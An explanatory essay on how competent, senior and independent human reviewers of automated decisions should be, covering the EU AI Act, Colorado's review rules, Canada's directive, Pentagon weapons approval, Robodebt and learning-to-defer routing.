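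The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera feed against a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. One reviewer may catch what the other missed, but the second check helps much less if both lack the same knowledge, so it can't replace expertise in the domain. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where some of the most serious consequences of a false match arise.

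The Act's text is clearer on authority than on competence. A reviewer who cannot overturn an output lacks a power that Article 14(4) lists and the authority that Article 26(2) requires. The European Commission discussed such reviewers in draft guidelines in 2026, but guidelines of this kind don't bind courts even when final.

The EU has also postponed these duties to December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. The list includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and decisions by public bodies about healthcare benefits. It doesn't mention a private insurer's decision on an individual claim, so these articles might not cover the refusal of the lung cancer drug at all.

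### A right to human review in Colorado

Colorado's statute fits the cancer example better because it covers decisions about insurance claims. After an adverse outcome, the patient could ask for "meaningful human review". The Colorado General Assembly defined this as review by someone the deployer designates who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained to conduct the review, consider relevant and available primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. She must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its main limitations, the types of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it.

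In the patient's case, primary evidence would include the pathology report, so the reviewer would be better informed than one who sees only "cheaper drug not tried". But the statute doesn't expressly require a reviewer who can understand the report. A clerk could take a course in conducting reviews, read every page, form an independent opinion and still not know what the mutation means.

The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, which Byte Back (2026) dates to 11 August 2026, addressed this gap. The department reasoned from the statute's wording that, to consider primary evidence, a reviewer needs an understanding of the subject "commensurate with the nature of, and negative consequences resulting from" the adverse outcome.

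The phrase covers both domain and stakes. When cancer treatment is refused, the nature of the outcome calls for a reviewer who knows oncology, and the possible consequences call for one who knows it well. The draft would have required the reviewer to have authority in every case, and to have more knowledge as the harm increased. That makes sense where more knowledge would reduce the risk of a bad mistake, but less sense where a serious decision depends on a simple fact, such as whether the patient's policy had lapsed. The reference to the "nature" of the outcome might allow for such cases, depending on how the authorities interpret it.

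Under the draft, a reviewer would also need training in accuracy and objectivity, the information that the system considers, and the subject matter. The reviewer should know enough about the subject to tell whether more evidence would be valuable and to understand that evidence, which is less than full expertise. A general physician could meet the first requirement by noticing a mutation he didn't recognise and realising that it might matter. To meet the second, he would also have to understand the literature on it.

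### Pressure, independence and automated help

The Colorado Department of Law's draft rule on reviewers' authority barred upper management from steering their decisions and required that they be protected from retaliation. This would have directly addressed the fears of the Polish job-centre clerks. The 1% goal that STAT reported at naviHealth could well count as steering if an insurer applied it to reviewers.

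The draft also required that, "whenever feasible", the reviewer be independent, meaning someone who had not made the original decision and was not a subordinate of the person who had. This requirement does little when the system made the original decision alone, because every employee is then independent. A company with three employees could say that independence wasn't feasible, and Colorado, unlike California, has no exemption for small businesses.

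Under another clause, automated decision-making technology could not assist in the review. This is sensible because a wrong suggestion can mislead even an experienced reviewer, as it did the radiologists in the mammogram experiment. But the statute's definition of the technology leaves out databases, calculators, and tools used solely to summarise, organise or translate information for human review. An oncologist could probably still have software find the biopsy result in a long medical record. She probably couldn't use a program that recommends drugs for a particular mutation, even if it was independent of the insurer's system and more accurate.

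This bar is hard to reconcile with the draft's account of what a review can be. If a request suggested that the system had malfunctioned, the reviewer could have someone correct the system and run the case again, which means using automated technology in the review. If the request suggested that the system had lacked important information, used the wrong factors or been applied to an unusual case, the reviewer would probably have to examine further evidence.

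These kinds of review need different competence, and the reviewer has to choose between them. In one of the draft's examples, a shop's system refuses a customer a credit card, and the customer asks for a review. The reviewer audits the system, finds that it worked properly and that the customer's credit score was too low, and closes the case without a substantive review of the underlying evidence.

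The cancer insurer's system might also be working properly when it refuses a costly drug because the patient hasn't tried a cheaper one. A reviewer who understands only the system could confirm this and stop. He would need some knowledge of oncology to see that the mutation makes the case unusual and that he should look at the medical evidence. The draft's training rule was important because a reviewer without subject knowledge may choose the wrong kind of review before he opens the file.

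The department also proposed treating a full reversal as a sign that a review had been meaningful. This is a weak test, because even the bail judges' mistaken overrides would have passed it. A reviewer who carefully examines a correct refusal and confirms it has done the job just as well. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports questions at the 26 October public hearing about whether the standard should depend on the independence and quality of the review or on whether the reviewer changes the outcome. Independence and quality are the better choice, though they are much harder to judge from a record.

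### When a company may decline to review

The right to a review in Colorado extends only as far as is "commercially reasonable". The August draft listed factors for judging this, none of them decisive alone:

- the type of review,
- how much harm the outcome does and whether anyone can reverse it,
- the value of examining the primary evidence,
- the company's size and capacity,
- the cost and technical feasibility of the review, and
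- the availability of qualified reviewers.

The company would have to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable.

The draft presumed that a review was reasonable when a decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need, such as when a property company declines to renew a low-income tenant's lease. The company could rebut the presumption by showing that a review was technically or financially impossible, or could not change the outcome. Cancer treatment looks like a basic human need too, although the draft's examples of the presumption all concern housing. To show that a review could not change the outcome, an insurer would presumably need the opinion of somebody who understood the case, and getting that opinion would involve much of the work of a review.

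The limit works against the requirement that reviewers understand the subject. The more knowledge a state demands of reviewers, the fewer people qualify and the more they cost, which helps a company argue that it need not offer a review. An insurer might find it easier to justify not offering a review for a rare cancer, which few oncologists treat, than for a common one. But without the limit, a small lender might have to hire an outside specialist for every disputed application. The presumption for basic needs is a reasonable compromise, because it makes the limit harder to invoke where the harm is worst.

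The draft gave companies 45 days to complete a review, which is a long time for a patient with lung cancer to wait. It also required companies to suspend the outcome in the meantime where possible. A landlord can do this by letting a tenant stay for another month, but it is less clear how an insurer would suspend its refusal to pay for a drug that the patient has never received.

### Objections to the drafts

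The department published an interim draft on 6 October 2026 in response to the first round of comments. According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus*, the draft included a presumption, which employers could rebut, that a tool had materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the tool's score or recommendation and the decision matched it. The article also advises employers to use qualified reviewers from inside or outside the company. An insurer that employs no oncologist could then pay one to review disputed refusals.

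Business groups objected to the presumption and to the timetable. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, said the department had made some constructive changes but still went beyond the statute and imposed requirements that companies could not feasibly meet. He asked for at least twelve months to comply after publication of the final rules, a grace period, or staged deadlines that put the most important duties, such as meaningful human review, first.

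The department had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw replied that the department had not defined these words and that such a statement would not bind it later. He also complained that it had published no numerical estimate of compliance costs. Both complaints are fair. A rough estimate would be useful because the cost of qualified reviewers helps determine when a review is commercially reasonable. But it would need an accompanying estimate of the harm from wrong decisions, which is harder to measure.

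The presumption is easier to defend because it spares the authorities from having to prove that a score influenced a manager who agreed with it. It will sometimes be wrong, since a manager who reads the whole file may reach the same answer as the system independently. Legal 500 reports that some speakers at the hearing wanted the standard to depend on whether the decision-maker relied on the technology, and that commenters asked what evidence would prove independent judgement. Asking managers to record their own view before they see the score would provide some evidence.

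Consumer groups wanted the department to go further. The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay jointly submitted comments in favour of stronger rules. Consumer advocates at the hearing also warned against changes that could weaken consumers' position.

### The adopted rules and the xAI lawsuit

Colorado adopted its rules on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, the rules kept much of the commercial-reasonableness test from August. The factors still include harm to the consumer, cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified personnel. A company that declines to review a decision must support that choice with specific evidence, as before.

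The article is a short summary for lenders and doesn't mention the August standards on subject understanding, independence, steering or automated help. It could easily have left them out for brevity, so their absence doesn't show whether Colorado kept or dropped them. An insurer deciding whether it needs an oncologist should work from the adopted text, not the August wording. Either way, the statutory definition requires a reviewer to have authority and training, consider the primary evidence and not default to the output.

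The statute takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may come later because the AI company xAI has challenged it in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, until 17 December, to ask the court to block the law. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the law until 14 days after the court rules on that motion, though xAI may decide not to file one. The order does not cancel companies' duties, so a company that waits for the ruling could have only two weeks to recruit and train reviewers.

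Even without the lawsuit, enforcement would be lenient at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the statute, so a patient can't sue an insurer under it for using an unqualified reviewer. Through 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company notice and 60 days to fix a problem before seeking penalties, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026). An insurer could respond by replacing the clerk with an oncologist, which would improve later reviews but wouldn't by itself reopen a refusal the clerk had already confirmed.

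### How much competence is enough?

None of these laws sets a level of competence that a deployer could test. The terms "necessary" in the AI Act and "commensurate" in Colorado's August draft require the deployer to consider the circumstances, but leave the first judgement to it. An insurer that wants to save money will be tempted to decide that a general physician is enough, and it may need to ask an oncologist to find out that this is wrong.

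Legislators have good reasons not to set a single standard for reviewers in a general law. The same statute may cover school admissions, mortgages and cancer drugs, and legislators can't list the right expert for each. A fixed qualification could also force a company to pay a specialist to check whether a form was complete. Some health laws are more specific and require a licence or a specialty.

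How competent a reviewer needs to be also depends on how often the AI system is wrong. In the earlier calculation, where the system was wrong in 5% of cases and both kinds of error were equally bad, the reviewer's rate of catching errors had to be more than 19 times her rate of mistaken overrides. If an update lowers the system's error rate to 1%, her rate of catching errors has to be more than 99 times her rate of mistaken overrides. A fixed legal standard of competence could therefore become too low after a software update.

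The laws don't require deployers to measure either rate. Colorado's August draft would have made companies record the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the evidence available, the time of the review, the decision and a written justification. An investigator could use such a record to find a clerk who confirmed a cancer refusal in forty seconds, but it would be less useful for finding a general physician who spent an hour on the file and wrote two sensible pages but was wrong about the mutation.

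The phrase "does not default to the system output" in the Colorado statute has a similar problem, because the statute doesn't say how often a reviewer may agree with the system before agreement becomes a default. A fixed limit would be a mistake, because reviewers could meet it by overturning correct decisions. The agreement rate alone wouldn't show whether a reviewer was defaulting, so a regulator would also need other evidence, such as whether the reviewer catches planted errors.

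## Should higher stakes call for a different reviewer?

An organisation can take more care over its gravest decisions by sending them to a more senior reviewer or a more knowledgeable one. The "commensurate" standard in Colorado's August draft called for more knowledge. Many approval systems rely on seniority, perhaps because every organisation knows its staff's ranks but few keep a record of their expertise.

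A senior reviewer helps when people disagree about what the organisation ought to do. Suppose the costly lung cancer drug would give the patient about four more months and cost $200,000. Whether the insurer should spend its customers' premiums that way is only partly a medical question. The medical part needs an oncologist, but an oncologist has no special right to settle the whole question. The head of claims can settle it for the company. She can also change the rule that patients must try the cheaper drug first, and she can lose her job if she gets it badly wrong.

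High-stakes cases often raise both kinds of question, so many organisations have experts advise and senior people decide. But a senior person who hasn't understood the case tends to approve whatever the experts recommend, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, and is then accountable for a decision that the experts really made.

### What a review has to be worth

In the earlier illustration, the expert prevented a net 11 errors per 1,000 cases, or 0.011 per case. Suppose she costs $100 a case, and let L be the cost of a wrong decision, including the patient's losses as well as the insurer's. Her review is better than no review if

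0.011 × L > $100,

which means that a wrong decision must cost more than about $9,090. An insurer would waste money by having her check refusals of $40 ankle braces. A wrongly refused cancer drug costs far more than $9,090 on any sensible valuation. This is the economic case for proportionality: the price of a review is roughly the same whatever the case, but the benefit grows with the stakes.

The same reasoning can justify several tiers of reviewer. A specialist in this cancer might charge $400, catch 90% of the system's errors and wrongly override only 1% of its correct outputs. She would prevent a net 0.0355 errors per case. That is 0.0245 more than the ordinary expert prevents, for an extra $300, so she is worth the extra money when a mistake costs more than about $12,245.

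| Cost of a wrong decision | Cheapest sensible choice |
|---|---|
| Below about $9,090 | No individual review |
| About $9,090 to $12,245 | The expert |
| Above about $12,245 | The specialist |

Higher stakes also make a bad reviewer more expensive. The non-expert in the illustration added 0.0375 errors per case. Whatever his rank, his review adds an average loss of $37.50 per case if a wrong decision costs $1,000, and $3,750 if it costs $100,000.

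Seniority also matters because it affects whether overrides stand. If managers reverse half of the expert's overrides, good and bad alike, she prevents only 0.0055 errors per case and the threshold doubles to about $18,180. A senior person who backs her can therefore be worth as much as a second expert.

These figures are invented, and the thresholds are sensitive to them. If the system's error rate falls from 5% to 4%, the expert's threshold rises from $9,090 to more than $20,800. The result also depends on whose losses count. An insurer that counts only its own, such as the occasional lawsuit, will set L far too low and conclude that almost no cases justify review by an oncologist.

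### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government applies proportionality to whole systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before putting an automated decision system into production. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the assessment is an online questionnaire with weighted questions about the system's design, algorithm and data, the type of decision and the likely impact. The answers produce a score that places the project at a level from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high impact).

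The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* says the level also varies with how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible. Appendix C of the directive sets the requirements for each level.

| Level | Who makes the final decision | Peer review of the system | Who approves its operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system may | None | No special approval |
| 2 | The system may | At least one expert | No special approval |
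| 3 | A person | At least one expert | The deputy head, who is the department's top civil servant |
| 4 | A person | At least two experts | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The directive has kept much the same pattern since 2019, though its wording changes. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept the link between impact level and requirements, and the government's peer-review guidance (Government of Canada, 2025) still starts at level 2. Departments should check the current text for their exact duties.

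As the impact level rises, the scale requires more expertise and more seniority, but from different people. Peer reviewers provide the expertise, and the deputy head or the ministers provide the seniority. Both review the system as a whole. If a federal agency ran the insurer's cancer system, an oncologist might approve its rules during peer review, since trying the cheaper drug first is reasonable for most patients. The patient with the unusual mutation would then depend on the official who makes the final decision in her case, and a high impact level alone would not require that official to be an oncologist.

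Two of the rules make the scale harder to evade. Safeguards do not lower a project's level, so a department can't reduce the scrutiny of its system by promising a thorough human review. The directive also applies even if an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department can't avoid the rules by having a clerk sign off, as it might under a law with an exemption for human involvement.

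### Strikes and autonomous weapons

Armed forces tie the reviewer's rank to the stakes more directly. Before a planned air strike, US planners estimate how many civilians it is likely to kill, and rules of engagement can require a commander to get a superior's approval if the estimate exceeds a set number. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve any strike that planners expected to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he had approved them all.

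This doesn't prove that he approved them without thinking, because commanders had good reason to propose only strikes they expected him to accept. He could also judge whether a target was worth the deaths, and answer for them to the president and Congress. But he depended on the planners to estimate those deaths. If they had estimated that 15 people were in a building that held 60, the strike would never have reached him.

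Outsiders can't easily tell where such limits lie now. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report from June 2026, says the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. The new doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, although a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If AI initiates the action, the person monitoring it has less time to ask a superior.

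For autonomous weapons, the US military requires senior approval of the weapon in addition to the ordinary rules on its use. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

1. The military service developing the weapon determines whether an exemption applies. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles.
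2. If none applies, three officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
3. The service tests the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an adversary that adapts, and lawyers check that it complies with the law of war.
4. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research.
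5. If the service later changes the algorithms, missions or targets so much that the weapon falls outside the original approval, it must go through both reviews again.

The three signatories are all senior, but they come from different fields and rely on a separate testing office and on lawyers for much of what they need to know. This is a better design than a single powerful signature, but the review could lose its value if that support weakened, even if all three still signed. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office's funds by two-thirds. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the review into law and make that same office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as expected.

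It is unclear how useful the review has been in practice. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it (Breaking Defense, 2023). Either no weapon had qualified, or officials had waived the review, since the deputy secretary may waive most of it. Congress has since passed a law requiring the defence secretary to notify its defence committees of any waiver within 30 days and give the reasons, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

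The directive is also under revision. As of March 2026, its latest update dated from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recounts that a presidential memorandum on 5 June ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and the new version was still not public at the end of that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian article relaying Washington Post reporting. The 2023 procedure may therefore be replaced soon.

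CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that the revision should also cover software that picks targets and directs other weapons. It says people still read the directive as covering drones and missiles, although the decision to strike is increasingly made in the software that commands them. If CSIS is right, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials could spend months reviewing a single drone and never review the software that directs a thousand drones.

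### Who signs off on a new AI model

Some AI developers have their own approval chains for releasing models that might do severe harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI's process starts with two thresholds. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines *High* capability as the power to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and *Critical* capability as the power to open new ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

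OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates expert review from senior approval. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, examines whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, more testing or stronger protections. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can demand reports from the leadership, and the board can reverse a decision. The framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) published a new governance framework in May to meet legal requirements, but said the older one remained the foundation.

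The safety leaders are in much the same position as the oncologist whose opinion a claims manager can set aside. The committee above the managers improves the safety leaders' position if it learns when the leadership has rejected their advice and can understand why. OpenAI has put some expertise on that committee, which Zico Kolter chairs. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would join it.

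The directors' motives matter too. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. Few insurers work under such a rule. The group regards the rule as the most important concession that the attorneys general of California and Delaware won when they let OpenAI restructure.

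The team that gathers evidence for a decision can have a less secure place in an organization than the people who approve it. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, says that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave its duties to other groups. Those groups may do the work just as well. But a formal approval chain doesn't show whether testers have three months or a week to test a model.

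### When senior people know less, or take too long

Critics of escalation point out that a case often loses detail as it moves up an organization. The clerk has the file, the oncologist has read it, and the head of claims has a one-page summary. This is a good objection to treating rank as a substitute for knowledge, and the best reply is to separate the medical question from the policy question. The insurer could treat the oncologist's view of the medicine as binding unless a second oncologist disagrees, and let the head of claims refuse the drug only on grounds of policy, in writing. She would then have to say "we don't pay this much for four months" instead of citing a medical argument that she can't assess. Some executives would hate this, and the rule is partly intended to make them uncomfortable.

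Senior reviewers are also scarce, so cases wait for them. An oncologist who needs 20 minutes per file can read 24 in an eight-hour day, so if the system sends her 40 a day, the queue grows by 16 a day. The cost of a review should include the harm done by waiting. If the delay does an average of $50 of harm per case, the review effectively costs $150, and a mistake has to cost more than about $13,640 before the review is worthwhile. For a patient whose cancer is spreading, a three-week delay might do more harm than the average wrong decision.

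The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, tried to deal with this problem in a memo on counter-drone equipment signed in September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he gave every approval hurdle a responsible owner, a deadline and a route for escalation, and told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. If an approver hasn't answered within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. Officials may grant temporary approval if tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, and should reuse the results of earlier reviews. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the department issued a corrected copy in November, so some of these terms may have changed.

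Insurers could copy most of this. The deadlines and named owners are sensible, as is the rule against repeating a safety review when nothing relevant has changed. The treatment of refusals is more worrying. ExecutiveGov mentions that an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force, but mentions no such requirement for one who approves it. This gives a tired official a reason to approve. Requiring a short explanation either way would take a little time and remove that bias.

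Senior people can also make decisions in advance. Officials did this for a whole category of weapons when they exempted those that defend a ship against a sudden attack, so the crew doesn't have to call Washington during one. An insurer's medical director could similarly decide with an oncologist that any reviewer may immediately approve a drug for a listed mutation, and that only refusals need to go to someone more senior. This speeds up the easy cases and leaves the specialist more time for the others.

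### When nobody can see the stakes yet

A rule that sends serious cases to better reviewers works only if someone can recognise which cases are serious. The lung cancer file is labelled "cheaper drug not tried", as are thousands of trivial files. Someone would need some knowledge of oncology to see that this refusal could lead to the patient's death, so the insurer may need an expert to identify the cases that require expert review.

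This objection holds for fine distinctions, but rough ones take little expertise. The clerk can see that the diagnosis is cancer, that the drug is expensive and that a delay might be irreversible, and she can send the file on without knowing anything about mutations. She should also be free to escalate a case just because it looks odd. Canada's questionnaire uses similarly rough signs, and departments have to update it on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. The Pentagon's rule on modified weapons serves the same purpose as these updates, because a weapon that was safe against one set of targets may not be safe against another.

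Crude signs miss some cases. To check for these, an insurer could have its oncologist read a random 1% of the files that the rules didn't send to a reviewer. At $100 per file, this adds an average of $1 to the cost of a low-stakes case. If she keeps finding serious mistakes, the rules are leaving out cases that need a reviewer.

People who classify cases also have an interest in the result. A department that wants to avoid ministerial approval will be tempted to score its project at level 3, and a claims manager with a backlog to classify too many claims as routine. Publishing the assessment, as Canada requires, at least lets outsiders challenge the score. Private insurers would need an auditor with access to the files to check their classifications.

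### Robodebt and the sum of small decisions

Proportional review can also fail when each decision is minor but there are very many of them. Australia's Robodebt scheme is the clearest case. It was simple automation without machine learning, but a more advanced system would have the same problem.

Centrelink based benefits on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax records gave their annual income, so the scheme divided the annual figure evenly among the year's 26 fortnights. A student might have earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging would assign her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which she had earned nothing. Unless she could produce old payslips, she would appear to owe money.

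When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the debts that the government had unlawfully claimed from some 433,000 people at about A$1.76 billion, or about A$4,070 each. If the two currencies are treated as equal, the average debt is well below the $9,090 at which the expert's review began to pay for itself, so a deployer that applied the threshold mechanically would have let the computer send the letters.

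However, the threshold is based on a system that is wrong in 5% of cases. If half of the debts were wrong, the same expert would prevent a net 0.29 errors per case, and her review would pay for itself once a mistake cost more than about $345. A modest sample of early cases would have shown that the error rate was far above 5%. The threshold is also based on errors occurring independently, but here one faulty method produced them all.

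The Royal Commission into the scheme, led by the judge Catherine Holmes, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report. Its findings are evidence against relying on seniority alone to protect the public. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 omitted this advice and indicated that no new legislation was necessary. Some of the most senior people in the country therefore approved the scheme without the most important fact, which fairly junior people already had.

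The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why his department no longer thought the law would have to change. Morrison rejected the finding. Whether or not it was fair, asking that question required no legal training. A senior reviewer who can't judge a technical answer can still notice that her experts have changed their minds and insist on knowing why.

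Competent reviewers of individual cases could not stop the scheme either. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, who had the legal knowledge and the power to set debts aside, ruled against debts based on averaging. The government did not appeal these rulings to the level where the tribunal published its decisions. Each ruling helped only the person who had brought the case, and the government kept sending letters to others.

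A deployer therefore has to consider the number of people affected when it decides how senior and knowledgeable a reviewer it needs, and that reviewer has to examine the method as well as the cases. Even at A$50,000, an opinion on the legality of averaging would have cost only about 12 cents for each person who later received an unlawful demand. The commission recommended that the government let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and that it give some body the power to monitor and audit them.

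The insurer's system could do the same kind of damage with claims far smaller than one for a cancer drug. Suppose it wrongly refuses a $500 physiotherapy claim because it can't read scanned referral letters. No single refusal would justify an expert's fee, but if the system makes the same mistake 20,000 times, patients lose $10 million. A clerk who notices the pattern needs a way to report it to someone who can switch the rule off.

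## How can each case reach someone who knows its domain?

An insurer that employs an oncologist still has to get the right files to her, and it can't have her read every file to find them. In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, Garicano (2000) modelled this problem and showed that a hierarchy based on knowledge is a natural solution when it is hard to match problems with the people who can solve them. People at the bottom learn to solve the most common or easiest problems, and specialists deal with the rarer or harder ones.

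At the insurer, the clerk would try every file first. She would pass what she couldn't settle to the general physician, and he would pass what he couldn't settle to the oncologist, who would never see a dispute about a lapsed policy. Nobody would have to sort the files in advance, because a failed attempt shows that a file needs someone else.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI agents to this model. An agent can do the routine work and refer the exceptions to people, as the insurer's system does, or it can be the specialist that people consult. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) gives a simple version in which every attempt by a machine or a person takes one unit of time. If a machine solves a problem with probability F, it refers a share 1 − F of its problems, so one person can serve 1/(1 − F) machines, or ten if F is 0.9.

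### Errors that nobody refers

The model in *The Turing Valley* depends on people and machines recognising when they have failed, because an agent finds out whether it can solve a problem by attempting it. This is realistic for a mechanic, who can see whether the engine starts. But when an AI system writes a fluent refusal based on the wrong medical reasoning, nothing shows that it failed.

Suppose the system is right in 90% of cases but recognises only one in five of its failures. It refers 2% of its cases to a specialist, so one specialist seems able to serve fifty machines, instead of the ten they could serve if the machines referred every failure. In the other 8% of cases, the system issues a wrong decision that no specialist has seen. A manager who looked only at the referral rate would think the system was doing very well.

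Engineers have looked for signals that could replace a person's sense of being out of their depth. One method is to ask a language model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) asked two small Qwen models each question 20 times. More agreement generally meant a better chance of being right on mathematics problems, but it made almost no difference on multiple-choice medical questions. Even when all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

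The same models gave a useful signal in mathematics and a poor one in medicine, so a deployer has to test the signal in the intended domain. Stronger models may do better.

### Learning to defer

A deployer can train software to predict who is most likely to be right about each case, rather than relying on the AI system to detect its own failures. Computer scientists call this *learning to defer*. An earlier method, which dates back to C. K. Chow's work in 1970, hands a case to a person whenever the system's confidence falls below a fixed level, even if that person is no more likely to be right.

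*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) compared the system with the person directly. The method also applies when there are several people to choose from.

- **Inputs:** the information about the case that the system can read, and the people who could take it.
- **Training data:** past cases, with the correct answer and the answer a person gave.
- **Rule:** for each person, estimate the probability of a correct answer in this case and subtract the cost of asking. Choose the person with the highest result if it exceeds the AI's own probability of being right. Otherwise keep the AI's answer.
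- **Output:** either a decision or the name of the person who should make it.

Let p_j(x) be the probability that person j is right about case x, p_AI(x) the probability that the AI is right, and c_j the cost of asking person j, in the same units. The rule sends the case to the person with the highest p_j(x) − c_j, if that value is greater than p_AI(x).

The probabilities are for the individual case, so they are more useful than a general ranking of reviewers. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) gives an example with two language models. One answered 47% of a broad set of questions correctly and the other 32%, but the weaker model was better at college chemistry.

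Mozannar and Sontag also considered experts who have information the software lacks. An oncologist, for example, may read a scanned letter that the insurer's system skipped. The software can learn that she tends to do well on a certain kind of file, but it can't detect that this letter decides the case.

How well the rule works depends on how accurate its probabilities are. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) reports that Verma and Nalisnick showed Mozannar and Sontag's training method could misestimate how often the expert was right. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extended Verma and Nalisnick's alternative to several experts and tested it on galaxy images, skin lesions and hate speech. The extended method produced more reliable probabilities than the older method and was often more accurate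 overall. More recent theory, such as Mao, Mohri and Zhong's *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), examines which training methods provably lead to the best available rule.

### When the AI's answer beats the physician's

Suppose that for requests like the lung cancer patient's, the AI system is 80% likely to be right, the oncologist 90% and the general physician 75%. Asking either doctor costs the equivalent of 5 percentage points of accuracy, as it would if an opinion cost $100 and a wrong decision cost $2,000.

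| Who decides | Chance of being right | Cost of asking | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Oncologist | 90 | 5 | 85 |
| General physician | 75 | 5 | 70 |

Under the rule, the case goes to the oncologist. If she is unavailable, the AI's answer stands and the physician isn't consulted. Higher stakes don't change this. If a wrong decision costs $100,000, a $100 opinion covers its cost if it raises accuracy by just 0.1 percentage points, so the oncologist is well worth consulting. But the physician is still less accurate than the system. Over 1,000 such cases, he would make 250 mistakes and the system 200.

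A law may forbid the insurer from letting the AI's answer stand by itself. Canada's directive does so at its two highest impact levels, and Article 22 of the GDPR can do so in Europe. The insurer then has to choose between the physician today and the oncologist later. Without the law, waiting for the oncologist is worthwhile if the delay lowers the value of her decision by less than 5 points, since her decision is worth 85 points and the system's is worth 80. With the law, the alternative is the physician's decision, worth 70, so waiting is worthwhile if the loss is less than 15 points.

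The physician could be right 80% of the time by signing whatever the system recommended, which Colorado's ban on defaulting to the output is meant to prevent. He might also do better than 80% by combining the system's answer with his own knowledge of, for example, the patient's kidneys. To find out whether he does, the insurer has to measure his accuracy when he can see the system's output, not just when he works without it.

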